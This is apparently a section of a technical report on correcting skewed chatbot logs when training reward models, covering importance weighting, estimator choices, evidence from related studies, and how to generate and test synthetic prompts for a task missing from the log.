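$$w(x,y_1,y_2)\;\propto\;\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\;\times\;\frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{target}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{log}}(y_2\mid x)}\;\times\;\frac{1}{e(x,y_1,y_2)}.$$

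The first factor corrects the mix of prompts. The second reweights the logged chatbot's responses to match those of another policy, usually a newer version. In the third, $e$ is the chance that a pair of responses gets a judgement after a user sees it. When paid annotators judge every pair they receive, $e$ is 1 and the third factor has no effect.

Propensities are most reliable when they come from the developer's own sampling design, because the developer doesn't have to guess them. The previous section suggested taking 2,000 prompts per task from 10,000 candidates, with 200 chosen at random and the rest by the highest variance in scores. If the developer draws the random 200 first, the top-ranked prompts, about 1,840 of them, are almost certain to be chosen, and every other candidate has a 2% chance. The developer can then use the whole sample to make estimates for ordinary requests by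 giving the top-ranked prompts a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 50. The effective sample size is only about 245, little better than the random 200 alone.

Response propensities can also be known, because a language model assigns a probability to each token (word fragment) it writes. The developer has to save those probabilities or keep the old model and its sampling settings. Randomised serving, in which the system picks at random which response to show, also gives known propensities.

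The chance that a user votes usually has to be estimated. Suppose users vote on 10% of concrete answers and 2% of clarifying questions. Weights of 10 and 50 restore the balance between the two kinds of response, provided that voters resemble non-voters within each kind. The weights fail when voting depends on whether the user liked the response. If satisfied users vote 10% of the time and dissatisfied users 5%, a response that half of users like gets 67% approval among voters. The log doesn't record what non-voters thought, so it can't be used to estimate those two rates.

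For prompts, the developer can estimate $p/q$ with a reference sample that represents the target, such as questions collected in a survey of people who do and don't use the chatbot. The usual method is to mix equal numbers of reference and logged prompts and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a prompt probability $c(x)$ of coming from the reference sample, then $c(x)=p(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, and so

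$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}.$$

A score of 0.8 gives a weight of 4, 0.95 gives 19, and 0.98 gives 49. Small errors in scores near 1 therefore cause large errors in the weights, and the log has the fewest prompts in that range.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, study this problem with a different estimator, based on kernels (functions that measure similarity between examples). They compare the target with a mixture of target and source, rather than with the source alone. If the mixture is half and half, the ratio can't exceed 2, which makes it easier to estimate. They then cut off the highest estimates and convert the rest back into ordinary weights. Large weights are still hard to estimate, because the conversion magnifies small errors. A weight of 20 corresponds to a mixed ratio of 1.905,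 and a weight of 39 to 1.95, so an error of 0.045 nearly doubles the weight. The cut-off limits the harm from such errors. Their guarantees require the number of unlabelled examples to grow faster than the number of labelled ones. A chatbot developer has plenty of logged prompts, so the limiting factor is the number of reference prompts.

A classifier can also be too good at telling datasets apart. Suh and Chang's classifier could still distinguish public chat logs after they had matched the logs' tasks and topics. A classifier trained to separate a log from a survey would pick up similar habits of phrasing, perhaps including survey participants' use of full sentences. Its weights would then favour logged prompts that sound like survey answers. It seems safer to give the classifier only features that could plausibly affect which response is better, such as task, language and difficulty, though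 this leaves any other difference uncorrected.

### Clipping, softer weights and other estimators

Clipping weights at a maximum is the simplest way to control large ones, but it effectively changes the target mix. In the running example, clipping at 5 raises the effective sample size from 1,825 to 4,180 but cuts the share of forms from 20% to 5.9%. Document summaries keep their weight of 5 and end up with four times the share that forms have, although the two tasks have equal shares in the original target.

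Another option is to raise every weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A power of 0 gives the unweighted loss, and a power of 1 gives the full correction. In the example, taking square roots ($\lambda = 1/2$) leaves forms with a 5.1% share, about the same as clipping does, and raises the effective sample size to 7,540. However, summaries get only 10.3% instead of 23.5%.

No single power is best everywhere. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit a model at each of several powers and average their predictions, using labelled source data and unlabelled target data to choose the mixture. Averaging often beat rules that pick one power, both in their simulations and on real data. But they used linear regression, where fitting several models takes little compute. Training several large reward models would take much more.

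Dividing the weighted sum by the number of pairs gives an unbiased estimate, but it can produce impossible values. Suppose a plain random draw contains 120 form pairs instead of 100. The weights add up to about 10,380, so a reward model that gets every pair right would appear to be 103.8% accurate. A self-normalised (Hájek) estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead, which gives 100%. It has a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows. The developer can do slightly better here by recalculating the form weight from the actual sample, as $0.2/0.012\approx 16.7$, which restores the 20% share exactly.

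Self-normalising within each small batch gives rare examples too little weight. With eight pairs per batch, only about one batch in thirteen contains a form pair. That pair gets nearly 80% of the weight in its batch, but forms get none in the other twelve, so on average they receive about 6% of the weight instead of 20%. Dividing each weight by the average across the whole dataset avoids this.

Doubly robust estimators add a prediction for prompts that nobody has judged. Suppose the developer wants the share of answers that humans would find acceptable under the target mix. Let $m(x)$ be a language model's prediction for prompt $x$, and let $a_i$ be 1 if a human accepted the answer to prompt $x_i$ and 0 otherwise. With $M$ unjudged prompts $x'_j$ drawn from the target mix, the estimate is

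$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} m(x'_j)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\big(a_i-m(x_i)\big).$$

Suppose the model predicts that 60% of all answers about forms are acceptable. For the 100 judged answers, it predicts 58%, but humans accept only 50%. The estimate for forms is then $60-8=52\%$. The correction removes the model's bias when the weights are right, and it averages to zero, whatever the weights are, when the predictions are right on average. If both the weights and the predictions are wrong, the estimate can still be badly wrong. Good predictions also make the estimate more precise, because the large weights then multiply smaller differences. In principle, a developer could train a reward model in the same way, using a language model's verdicts on many form pairs and correcting them with the 100 human verdicts, but with so few human verdicts on forms, the correction would be noisy.

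### What a weight can't restore

The sixth task has no logged prompts, so its weight would be its target share divided by zero. If the software skips tasks without data, the result is worse than an error message, because the other tasks make up its share and the reported loss appears to cover the whole target. A doubly robust estimate wouldn't fail this way, but for the missing task it would consist entirely of the language model's prediction, with no human judgement to check it.

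Weighting also fails to correct for selection within a stratum, which is harder to notice. Suppose half the people who need help with forms are accountants, each with a 2% chance of appearing in the data, and half are first-time filers, each with a 0.2% chance. Accountants write ten of every eleven form prompts in the data. If the reward model is wrong on 10% of accountants' pairs and 40% of first-time filers' pairs, its true error rate on forms is 25%, but its error rate in the data is 12.7%. Every form pair gets the same weight of 20, so weighting gives the error rate on forms more influence but leaves it at 12.7%.

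It is hard to measure how much this matters in practice, because the people missing from a log are also missing from the test. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, avoid the problem by starting with a complete sample and selecting from it. They gave Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model 1,000 arithmetic problems. They also gave it a copy of each problem with one intermediate value changed, and checked whether it reached the new correct answer. A program could calculate every answer, so they knew the true success rate on the changed problems was 50.7%.

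Some evaluations of this kind include only problems that the model originally answered correctly. On the 515 problems that met this condition, the success rate was 58.1%, which is 7.4 percentage points too high. Pan and Pan show that such a gap always equals

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,C)}{P(C=1)},$$

where $A$ is 1 if the model succeeds on the changed problem and $C$ is 1 if the problem enters the sample. The same formula gives the error for the accountants, with the reward model's mistakes as $A$.

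They then tried to remove the gap by inverse propensity weighting. Problems with more operations were less likely to enter the sample because fewer of them were answered correctly (75% of those with one operation and 30% of those with eleven). Weights from a logistic regression on the number of operations lowered the estimate only to 56.4%, removing 23% of the gap. Calculating a separate propensity for each number of operations lowered it to 55.5%, removing 34%.

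This poor result arose because the model's correct answers were unrepresentative even among problems of the same length. Among problems with eight operations, for example, the model succeeded on 50% of the changed versions in the selected sample and 41.5% overall. Imprecision from the weights doesn't explain the result, since the largest weight was 3.83 and the effective sample size was 472 out of 515. A developer who weights a log by task faces the same risk, because users who ask about a form may differ from those who don't.

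The 23% and 34% come from one model, one type of problem and one measured feature, so they don't predict what weighting would achieve on a chatbot log. Better features might remove more of the gap. The choice of feature mattered even here. In a related breakdown by Pan and Pan, differences between groups accounted for 42.8% of the gap when they grouped problems by number of operations, and 26.6% when they grouped the same problems by how far the change moved the correct answer.

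### Why weights may have little effect on a large model

Correct weights can make no difference to what a model learns, but they matter when the model is too simple to fit every group of examples. Suppose a reward model's only input is which response is longer, and people choose the longer response 30% of the time for everyday questions and 80% of the time for forms. If 98% of pairs are everyday questions and 2% are forms, the model learns that the longer response wins 31% of the time. If the two groups are weighted equally, it learns 55%. The weights determine how closely it fits each group.

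A reward model that also receives the task as input can learn 30% for one and 80% for the other, with or without weights. Statisticians call such a model well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters describes the truth everywhere. Zhang and colleagues show that in well-specified linear regression, the estimates for every power $\lambda$ converge to the same answer as data accumulate. Large weights then only add noise, so the unweighted loss is the better choice. If the model is misspecified, the answers differ, and only the full weights lead to the best model for the target. Real reward models presumably lie between these two cases. They are flexible enough to treat tasks differently, but 100 form pairs may not be enough for them to learn how.

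Large neural networks add another complication, because they can often fit every training example. If a reward model can push the loss on each pair towards zero, it minimises the weighted and unweighted sums at once. The Bradley-Terry loss shows how quickly the weights lose their influence. The force with which a pair pulls on the gap between its two scores is

$$\frac{w}{1+e^{m}},$$

where $m$ is the current gap in favour of the winner. When gaps are large, a pair with weight 20 and a pair with weight 1 pull equally hard once the first gap exceeds the second by $\ln 20\approx 3$. That is a big difference early on, when typical gaps are around 1. If the model keeps training until gaps reach 50, an extra 3 hardly matters.

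Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton reported this pattern in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019). Weights changed their classifiers early in training, but the effect faded as the networks separated the training examples. Penalising large parameters restored some of the effect. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), Wang, Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto traced the problem partly to the usual loss, which falls off exponentially. With a loss that falls off more slowly, the weights kept their influence even in networks that fit all their training data.

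Developers often train reward models for only one or two passes over the data, as Nvidia did with HelpSteer2, so they may stop before the effect of the weights fades. Disagreement between annotators also helps, since no model can bring the loss to zero on a pair that several people judged differently. But with only one judgement per pair, a large model can memorise the whole dataset, including its noise. The 100 form pairs are the easiest to memorise, and high weights make the model memorise them faster. A developer who uses weights should stop training early or penalise large parameters, and compare the weighted and unweighted models on form pairs held out from training.

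### Nearest evidence from recommender systems and translation

The evidence is most developed for recommender systems, because people choose which films and songs to rate, much as chatbot users choose which questions to ask. In *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues trained models on such ratings and tested them on ratings of randomly assigned items. Weighting each training rating by its inverse propensity made the predictions more accurate. Later methods, such as the doubly robust joint learning that Wang, Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, also predict the missing ratings.

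These tests are unusually good because users rated randomly assigned items, including ones they would never have picked. The tests also had the advantage of a recommender's catalogue, which lists every item a user didn't rate, while a chatbot developer has no such list.

A commercial translation system normally shows its single most probable translation, with no randomness, so every other translation has a propensity of zero and the support condition fails. *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) reports that training on such a log with simulated feedback still improved a translation system by up to 2 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

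Their method relied partly on self-normalisation. A system that maximises the total reward of the logged translations, each multiplied by its new probability, can raise that total by making every logged translation more likely, including the bad ones. Dividing by the sum of the new probabilities prevents this, so the system can improve only by moving probability from worse translations to better ones. Some variety also came from the inputs, because similar sentences led to different translations of the same phrase. A chatbot log has this kind of variety too, but it wouldn't help the nurse if every answer about shift changes relied on the same repealed rule.

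### Reweighting a reward model as the responses change

The closest experiment to preference training with chatbots corrects for changed responses. When reinforcement learning updates a policy, its responses become less like those on which the reward model learned, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model on the old judgements, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. The weight is the middle factor of the three-part formula,

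$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Each prompt's share appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so this correction leaves a skewed mix of tasks unchanged. The support condition holds in theory, because a language model assigns every possible response a nonzero probability. But a response with a tiny probability will almost certainly be absent from any real dataset.

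Their procedure starts with ordinary reward-model training. After every 100,000 responses of reinforcement learning, they calculate the weights, retrain the reward model and continue from the current policy. They also penalize drift from the latest policy instead of from the starting model. A larger reward model provided the judgements instead of people, and it also determined the final win rates against reference answers.

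| Task and model | Standard reinforcement learning | With two retrainings |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Short chatbot answers, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chatbot answers, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three training runs, and each of the others reports a single run. The chatbot gains are small enough that chance could explain them. When Ackermann and colleagues replaced the stand-in judge with GPT-4.1 nano, the win rate for summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%, so the result doesn't depend on one judge. Retraining increased total running time from 549 to 653 minutes.

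It's less clear that the weights caused the improvement. In a separate comparison on summaries, standard training won 59.6% of the time and the full method 71.7%. Changing only the drift penalty, with no weights and no retraining, reached 67.5%, so about two-thirds of the gain came without weighting. Each figure is from a single run, and standard deviations between runs in the main experiment were about two to three points.

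The weights were also very mild. A short chatbot answer can have 106 tokens, so a pair can have 212. If the new policy gave each of those tokens twice its old probability, the raw weight would be $2^{212}$, a number with 64 digits. To control such numbers, Ackermann and colleagues divide the new policy's probability by that of a mixture of 90% old policy and 10% new, which caps the ratio at 10. They then raise the ratio to the power 0.001. By their formula, a pair can gain at most about 0.2% in weight, but it can lose about 14% if every token has become half as likely. Stronger weights did no better. In tests without the mixture, powers from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3%, with no clear trend. All of these were above the 64.4% for standard training.

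Using only part of the weighting formula may be worse than not weighting at all. Weighted preference optimisation, an earlier method, multiplies each pair's DPO loss by the probability of its responses under the current policy, but doesn't divide by their probability under the old one. Ackermann and colleagues show that this is correct only if the old policy wrote every response with equal probability. In their experiments, the method beat ordinary DPO on Pythia 1B summaries, 47.0% to 43.7%, but did worse than ordinary DPO on chatbot answers with both models.

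None of these studies weights a chatbot's prompts towards a different mix of tasks. The recommender results suggest that weighting prompts could work if a developer knew the propensities well. The GLM-5.3 results suggest that a developer who knows only the task may correct a small part of the problem.

### A bound that separates prompts from responses

A theoretical result helps a developer decide which mismatch to fix first. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, ask how far an unweighted reward model's average score can be from the true average reward when both prompts and responses change. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is the model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution. Its error on the average reward in use is then at most

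$$C_{\text{prompt}}\times C_{\text{response}}\times \varepsilon .$$

The prompt factor is the root-mean-square weight on the logged prompts,

$$C_{\text{prompt}}=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)^{2}\right]}.$$

The response factor applies the same formula to the probabilities of responses to each prompt, then takes the largest value across prompts. Both factors are 1 when the target distribution matches the data, and they grow as the target shifts towards prompts or responses that are rare in the data.

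If we treat each task as a unit in the running example, the prompt factor is 2.34. Its square, 5.48, equals 10,000 divided by the effective sample size of 1,825, because both measure how uneven the weights are. If the reward model's typical error on the log is 0.1, its average score under the equal-fifths target can be wrong by up to 0.234, even if the chatbot's responses haven't changed.

Now suppose that the old policy gave a cautious answer 90% of the time and a detailed one 10% of the time, and that the new policy gives each half the time. If this is the largest change for any prompt, the response factor is

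$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{0.9}+\frac{0.5^2}{0.1}}\approx 1.67,$$

and the bound rises to about 0.39. The factors multiply because the worst case is a new kind of answer to a rare kind of question. If the target includes the sixth task, the prompt factor becomes infinite and the bound no longer gives any guarantee.

Tang and colleagues report no experiments, and the bound describes the worst case, so real errors may be far smaller. A developer also can't measure $\varepsilon$ from preference pairs, because the pairs don't determine the overall level of a prompt's scores. The factors are more useful for comparing ways of collecting data. Drawing the five logged tasks in their target proportions before annotation reduces the prompt factor to 1 but doesn't change the response factor, which falls only when the judged responses are more like the new policy's.

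## Writing synthetic prompts for missing tasks

Reweighting can't restore a task with no logged prompts, so prompts for the sixth task in the running example have to come from outside the log. Suppose that task is checking a payslip. The night nurse in Lille pastes hers into the chatbot and asks whether it includes her night premium. Payslips contain names, employers and salaries, so a privacy filter like compar:IA's would delete every such conversation, leaving none in the log even if people asked every day. A language model can write 2,000 payslip questions in an afternoon, but making them resemble what people would really ask is harder, and so is finding someone who can judge the answers.

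### Finding a task that the log doesn't contain

An outside list of tasks can expose gaps in a dataset, as an example from Nvidia in *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows. The researchers had been training on Open Assistant, whose prompts came from volunteers, and their model did poorly at rewriting, summarising, classifying, extracting information and answering questions about a supplied text. All five tasks were on OpenAI's list for InstructGPT, but the volunteers had contributed few prompts for them. The researchers suspected that volunteers disliked these tasks because each prompt needs a long reference text.

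Other lists have their own blind spots:

- Occupational lists such as O\*NET describe paid work, so they may include preparing a payroll but not checking your own payslip.
- Support requests come from people who already use the product.
- A payroll clerk or union representative could describe dozens of payslip questions in an interview, but mostly from people whose pay was wrong.
- Another chatbot's log has real prompts, but its users chose that chatbot too.

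A task missing from the log is a more convincing gap if it appears on two or three of these lists than if it appears on only one.

A task may appear in the log even if the developer has found no prompts for it, because developers often label only a random sample. If a task makes up a share $p$ of the log, a sample of $n$ prompts misses it completely with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. So if the developer labels 10,000 prompts and finds no questions about payslips, such questions could still make up as much as 0.03% of the log, or 300 prompts in a log of a million. Those 300 would be far more useful than 300 synthetic ones. To look for them, the developer can write ten payslip questions, embed them, and read the hundred most similar prompts in the whole log.

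The developer should also find out why the entry is empty. Users may not need help with the task, they may not trust the chatbot with it, or the developer's own filter may be deleting those conversations. The developer can easily check the filter by counting the tasks in filtered conversations before deleting the text. If the filter deletes 8,000 payslip conversations a month, the developer has evidence of demand and could ask some of those users for permission to use redacted versions.

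### Four ways to write the prompts

The oldest of the current methods expands a small set of seed prompts. Self-Instruct (2022) shows a language model a few examples and asks for a new one in the same style. CoT-Self-Instruct (Yu et al., 2025) adds a planning step, in which the model lists what two seeds have in common and plans a similar prompt before writing it. The method sorts the seeds into eight categories and draws both from the same category, because combining a story request with a coding request tends to produce an unnatural prompt.

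There are no logged seeds for payslips, so someone has to write the first ones. Twenty seeds make only 190 pairs, so about ten of the 2,000 prompts would have to come from each pair. With 64 seeds there are 2,016 pairs, enough to use a different pair for each prompt. A payroll clerk could probably write 64 questions in a day, though they would all reflect the problems that reach one payroll office.

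In persona-conditioned writing, the developer gives the model a description of a person, such as a student in her first job or a nurse with two employers, and asks what that person would want to know about a payslip. PersonaHub, a 2024 collection, has a very large number of such descriptions, inferred from web text. Changing the description varies the circumstances more than the wording, because the same model writes every prompt.

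Filling the cells of a taxonomy gives the developer the most control. Suppose the developer lists five kinds of payslip problem, five working patterns, four things the user might want and four levels of detail in the question. These combine into 400 cells, and five prompts per cell make 2,000. The developer must remove any cells that make no sense. The rest guarantee that rare combinations appear, but equal numbers per cell are no more realistic than equal numbers per task. *Less is Enough* (2026) instead derives the cells from a language model's internal activity. It uses a sparse autoencoder to split that activity into separate features, then prompts a generator to write an instruction that would naturally trigger a given feature. In principle, a developer could look for features that no logged prompt triggers, although this would miss any gap for which the model has no feature.

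The fourth method, Magpie (2024), needs neither seeds nor descriptions. Chat models learn from conversations in which a marker opens each user's turn. Magpie gives an aligned model only that marker, and the model continues with something a user might write. Without further steering, the results mostly follow whatever was common in the model's training conversations, so the method is a poor way to get prompts for a missing task.

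In *Flipping the Dialogue*, a more recent successor, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 343,951 WildChat conversations to write the user's messages. To make the model steerable, they had GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted and trained the model to write messages that fit the summary. Without a summary, nobody can direct the model to a particular task, but if the summary includes every detail, the model mostly repeats it. For payslips, a suitable summary might be "wants to know if night work was paid correctly", which leaves the wording and how much to reveal in the first message up to the model.

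### Filtering what the model writes

All of these methods produce some prompts that aren't worth judging. CoT-Self-Instruct wrote 32 candidates for each pair of seeds and kept one, so its 5,000 final prompts came from 160,000 candidates. The filters for removing weak prompts fall into four groups, which check for duplicates, realism, difficulty and answerability.

Deduplication works as it does for a log, except that synthetic prompts should also be compared with the seeds and any test set. To keep the prompts realistic, a reader can reject questions that no employee would ask, such as a request for a complete history of payroll deductions, and payslips whose figures can't all be true.

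The difficulty filter in CoT-Self-Instruct, a version of RIP, keeps the candidate prompt whose worst answer gets the highest reward score. This removes garbled prompts, but it also favours questions that the chatbot already answers well. For a missing task, the developer wants nearly the opposite. The reward model was also trained without any judgements about payslips, so its scores are least reliable for the very prompts the filter has to rank.

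Answerability is easiest to check when the question has a definite answer. For mathematics and science questions, Yu and colleagues had the generator write each question with its answer, then had a model answer it several times without seeing the generator's answer. They kept the question only if the model's most common answer matched the generator's. This cut 5,000 questions to 2,926, and the average accuracy of a model trained on them with reinforcement learning rose from 53.0% to 57.2%. Requiring only that most attempts agree with each other, whatever the generator's answer, kept 4,034 questions and gave an accuracy of 55.1%.

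Two models can agree on a wrong answer. If the generator and the answering model both rely on the repealed rule about night shifts, the question passes the filter with the wrong answer attached. The filter also drops sound questions that are hard, because the answering model often gets them wrong.

For payslip questions, a program can label some preference pairs without an annotator. It creates a payslip from known hours and rates, then plants an error, such as paying a nurse for twelve night hours when she worked fourteen. Because the developer knows the correct figure, the program can label the pair if exactly one of two responses finds the missing hours. Tulu 3 used a related method to build almost 20,000 pairs. GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one of its requirements, and a response to the rewritten prompt became the losing response to the original because it broke that requirement by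 design.

Stricter filtering doesn't always help. Tulu 3 also combined existing prompts with extra requirements, generated more than 66,000 pairs, and kept about 26,000 in which the winning response was verified to meet every requirement. Adding the verified pairs raised the score on a test of following precise instructions by only one point and slightly lowered the average across all tests. The final mix used the unverified version.

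### Paying people to write prompts

The main alternative is to commission prompts, as Nvidia did for HelpSteer. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, wrote about half of the dataset's 10,459 prompts, and Nvidia's team generated the rest from templates. The team rejected about 20% of a larger initial set. It put extra emphasis on the five tasks that Open Assistant lacked, although the shares given in the paper don't add up to 100%. The prompts average 2,492 characters, compared with 398 in Open Assistant, so they clearly contain the long reference texts that volunteers had avoided.

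For HelpSteer2, the same company went back to using mostly real users' prompts. It added its own prompts for document tasks, which made up less than 5% of the dataset, or at most about 530 prompts. Wang and colleagues chose those tasks partly because businesses often need them.

The Llama 3 70B reward model scored 88.8% on RewardBench when trained on HelpSteer2, but only 66.1% when trained on HelpSteer. This gap is weak evidence about whether commissioned prompts work worse than real ones, because HelpSteer also had just one annotator per response and took all of its responses from a single older model. RewardBench also isn't a test of the five tasks that HelpSteer was meant to improve.

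Suh and Chang give better evidence that paid writers don't write like users. They trained a classifier to identify which of seven datasets a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It recognised 86.0% of the conversations in Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker dataset, the highest rate of the seven. A model trained to imitate those crowdworkers was also the worst at predicting the messages in all six other datasets. Suh and Chang suggest that the crowdworkers' prompts may be formulaic.

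How the developer commissions the prompts probably matters a great deal, because someone paid to invent ten payslip questions has to imagine a problem. It seems better to recruit 200 shift workers, ask each to look at their latest payslip, and pay them for the one or two questions they actually have. This would yield fewer than 2,000 prompts, but it would provide excellent seeds for a generator and a small set of real questions for testing the synthetic ones.

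### Synthetic and real prompts compared

Yu and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on 5,000 preference pairs from each source, and a reward model chose the winning and losing responses in every case. The table shows the average win rate across AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, each judged by two language models. Before DPO, the model scored 27.1.

| Source of prompts | Unfiltered | With RIP filter |
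|---|---|---|
| Real users (WildChat) | 46.8 | 50.7 |
| Self-Instruct | 47.4 | 49.1 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 53.9 | 54.7 |

Ordinary synthetic prompts did about as well as real ones. Adding the planning step gave synthetic prompts a clear advantage, about seven points over unfiltered real prompts and four over filtered ones. The four-point figure is fairer because the synthetic prompts were modeled on WildChat prompts that had already passed the RIP filter. In a further experiment, where the model generated fresh responses during training, filtered synthetic prompts scored 67.1 and unfiltered real ones 63.1, but this comparison also favors the synthetic prompts.

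The synthetic prompts were also more complex and drew longer responses, which judges tend to like. Yu and colleagues adjusted the rewards for length in all conditions, but training on more complex prompts may itself help on these two tests. The synthetic prompts also covered the same eight categories as the real ones, which matters more for the payslip question. The experiment shows that a model can write useful prompts about familiar tasks, but it didn't test tasks with no seeds in the log.

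The earlier RIP study also has a synthetic version, Self-RIP. Yu and colleagues report that Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters beat many leading models after training on either the filtered WildChat prompts or the Self-RIP data. This doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts, because other organisations' models differ in nearly everything else too. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) comes closer by keeping the DPO procedure fixed while comparing public datasets, and finds that a smaller, curated mixture beats larger individual datasets. But those datasets differ in their responses and judgements as well as their prompts.

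Tulu 3 reports weaker results for synthetic prompts. The researchers added three sets of persona-written preference data to an existing mix, one each for precise instructions, mathematics and code. Only the first improved the skill it targeted, and the other two slightly lowered the average score. A developer who generates 2,000 payslip prompts therefore can't assume that the chatbot will get better at payslips.

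In the same experiments, adding the persona-written instruction prompts to a base mix gave an average score of 60.84, and adding unused WildChat prompts instead gave 60.86. The two sets differed in size and in how the researchers made the pairs, so the similar scores are at most weak evidence that the two sources work equally well. Adding the persona prompts to the best mixture, which already included WildChat prompts, lowered its average from 62.27 to 61.99, about as much as scores varied between repeated runs of the project's earlier training stage. The final mix for the 8B model still includes the persona set, at about 7% of 271,409 pairs, because it helped with precise instructions.

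Realistic wording seems to matter more when the training covers whole conversations. Suh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small chatbot, Qwen2.5-3B, in conversations with simulated users. Each copy had a different simulated user, but the judging models and training method stayed the same. The researchers then compared each copy with the original on WildBench.

| Simulated user during training | Win rate against the original |
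|---|---|
| A language model playing a user throughout | 55.4% |
| A real opening message, then role-play | 59.9% |
| Role-play with persona descriptions | 61.3% |
| A model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% |

The margins of error are under three points. The copy trained with real opening messages beat the copy trained with pure role-play 55.2% of the time, decent evidence that real opening messages help. Adding personas made no clear difference beyond that (51.0%). Larger role-playing models didn't help much either, but a larger fine-tuned simulator raised the win rate to 75.0%.

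WildBench may favour the fine-tuned simulator, because both come from WildChat. However, Suh and colleagues also ran a study with 283 people. The chatbot trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the original, while the one trained with role-play won 50.6%, no better than chance. On WildBench, these two chatbots differed most in creative writing, role-play and editing, and did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. Synthetic wording may therefore do less harm for payslip arithmetic than for asking how to raise the error with a manager.

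### Four failures and a test for each

Prompts from a chat model are usually tidier than prompts from people. Naous and colleagues ran 2,000 opening messages from each of three sources through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Its average confidence that a human wrote them was 90% for real users, 80% for their fine-tuned user model and 3% for GPT-4o playing a user. They had told GPT-4o to keep messages short and make occasional typos, so a better instruction probably won't fix this. Tidy prompts also make the chatbot look better than it is. GPT-4o scored 74.6% on coding and mathematics problems when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when the fine-tuned user model did.

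A developer can check whether synthetic prompts are too tidy by training a classifier to tell them from real ones. Suh and Chang's results suggest that this needs little data. Their three-way classifier was 65.3% accurate with 400 conversations per dataset and 72.5% accurate with 40,000, compared with about 33% for guessing. Requiring a two-way classifier to do no better than guessing (50%) would be too strict, because the same method told two releases of WildChat apart 62.8% of the time and other pairs of real logs more than 85% of the time.

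For a missing task, the classifier has no real prompts to learn from. If the developer compared synthetic payslip questions with the whole log, the classifier would learn that the log never mentions payslips, and filtering by its scores would delete the prompts the developer wanted. The developer can instead use the same generator to write prompts about tax and legal forms, which do appear in the log, and compare those with the real ones. If the classifier easily separates the two, the payslip prompts probably have the same flaws. The developer could also test the payslip prompts directly against the questions from 200 shift workers.

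Low variety is harder to notice when reading prompts one at a time, because each one looks fine. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports that its models wrote novel prompts in all 30 cases inspected, which shows that the models weren't copying their examples but not that a large set of prompts would differ from each other. Naous and colleagues measured variety by how few words 2,000 opening messages shared. Real users scored 94.0%, their fine-tuned model 94.6% and GPT-4o 74.4%. Vocabulary is only part of variety, so the developer should also embed equal numbers of synthetic prompts and real prompts from a neighbouring task, then compare how many near-duplicates each set contains.

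Some synthetic prompts describe needs that real users don't have. For example, a model might produce hundreds of well-written questions about comparing payslips across three countries because that combination appears in the taxonomy. A classifier or variety score would not catch this, but payroll clerks and shift workers could. The developer can show them an unlabelled mix of real and synthetic questions and ask how often they have met each problem in the past year. If they have met the problem in 80% of the real questions but only 30% of the synthetic ones, most of the synthetic prompts are about the wrong problems.

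Finally, annotators who don't have a payslip problem may choose the friendlier or longer answer. To check for this, the developer can have annotators and shift workers who have the problem judge the same 200 pairs of answers. If the shift workers agree with each other on 80% of pairs but the annotators agree with them on only 62%, the annotators are missing much of what matters to the people asking. It may help to show annotators a written description of what the user wants, as Suh and colleagues did for their judging models. Closing some of the gap will take expertise, though, and Naous and colleagues say that simulation doesn't replace work with experts in fields such as law.

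### What 2,000 payslip pairs cost the other tasks

Giving payslips 2,000 of the running example's 10,000 pairs cuts each of the five logged tasks from 2,000 pairs to 1,600. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, as assumed earlier, the error on each of those tasks rises by 12%.

This assumes every judgement costs the same. If a payroll specialist charges four times as much as an ordinary annotator, 2,000 payslip pairs use up 80% of the money.

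| Plan for payslips | Payslip pairs | Pairs for each other task | Rise in the other tasks' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,000 | none |
| Ordinary annotators | 2,000 | 1,600 | 12% |
| Specialists | 2,000 | 400 | 124% |
| Specialists, fewer pairs | 500 | 1,600 | 12% |
| 500 from specialists, 1,500 with planted errors | 2,000 | 1,600 | 12% |

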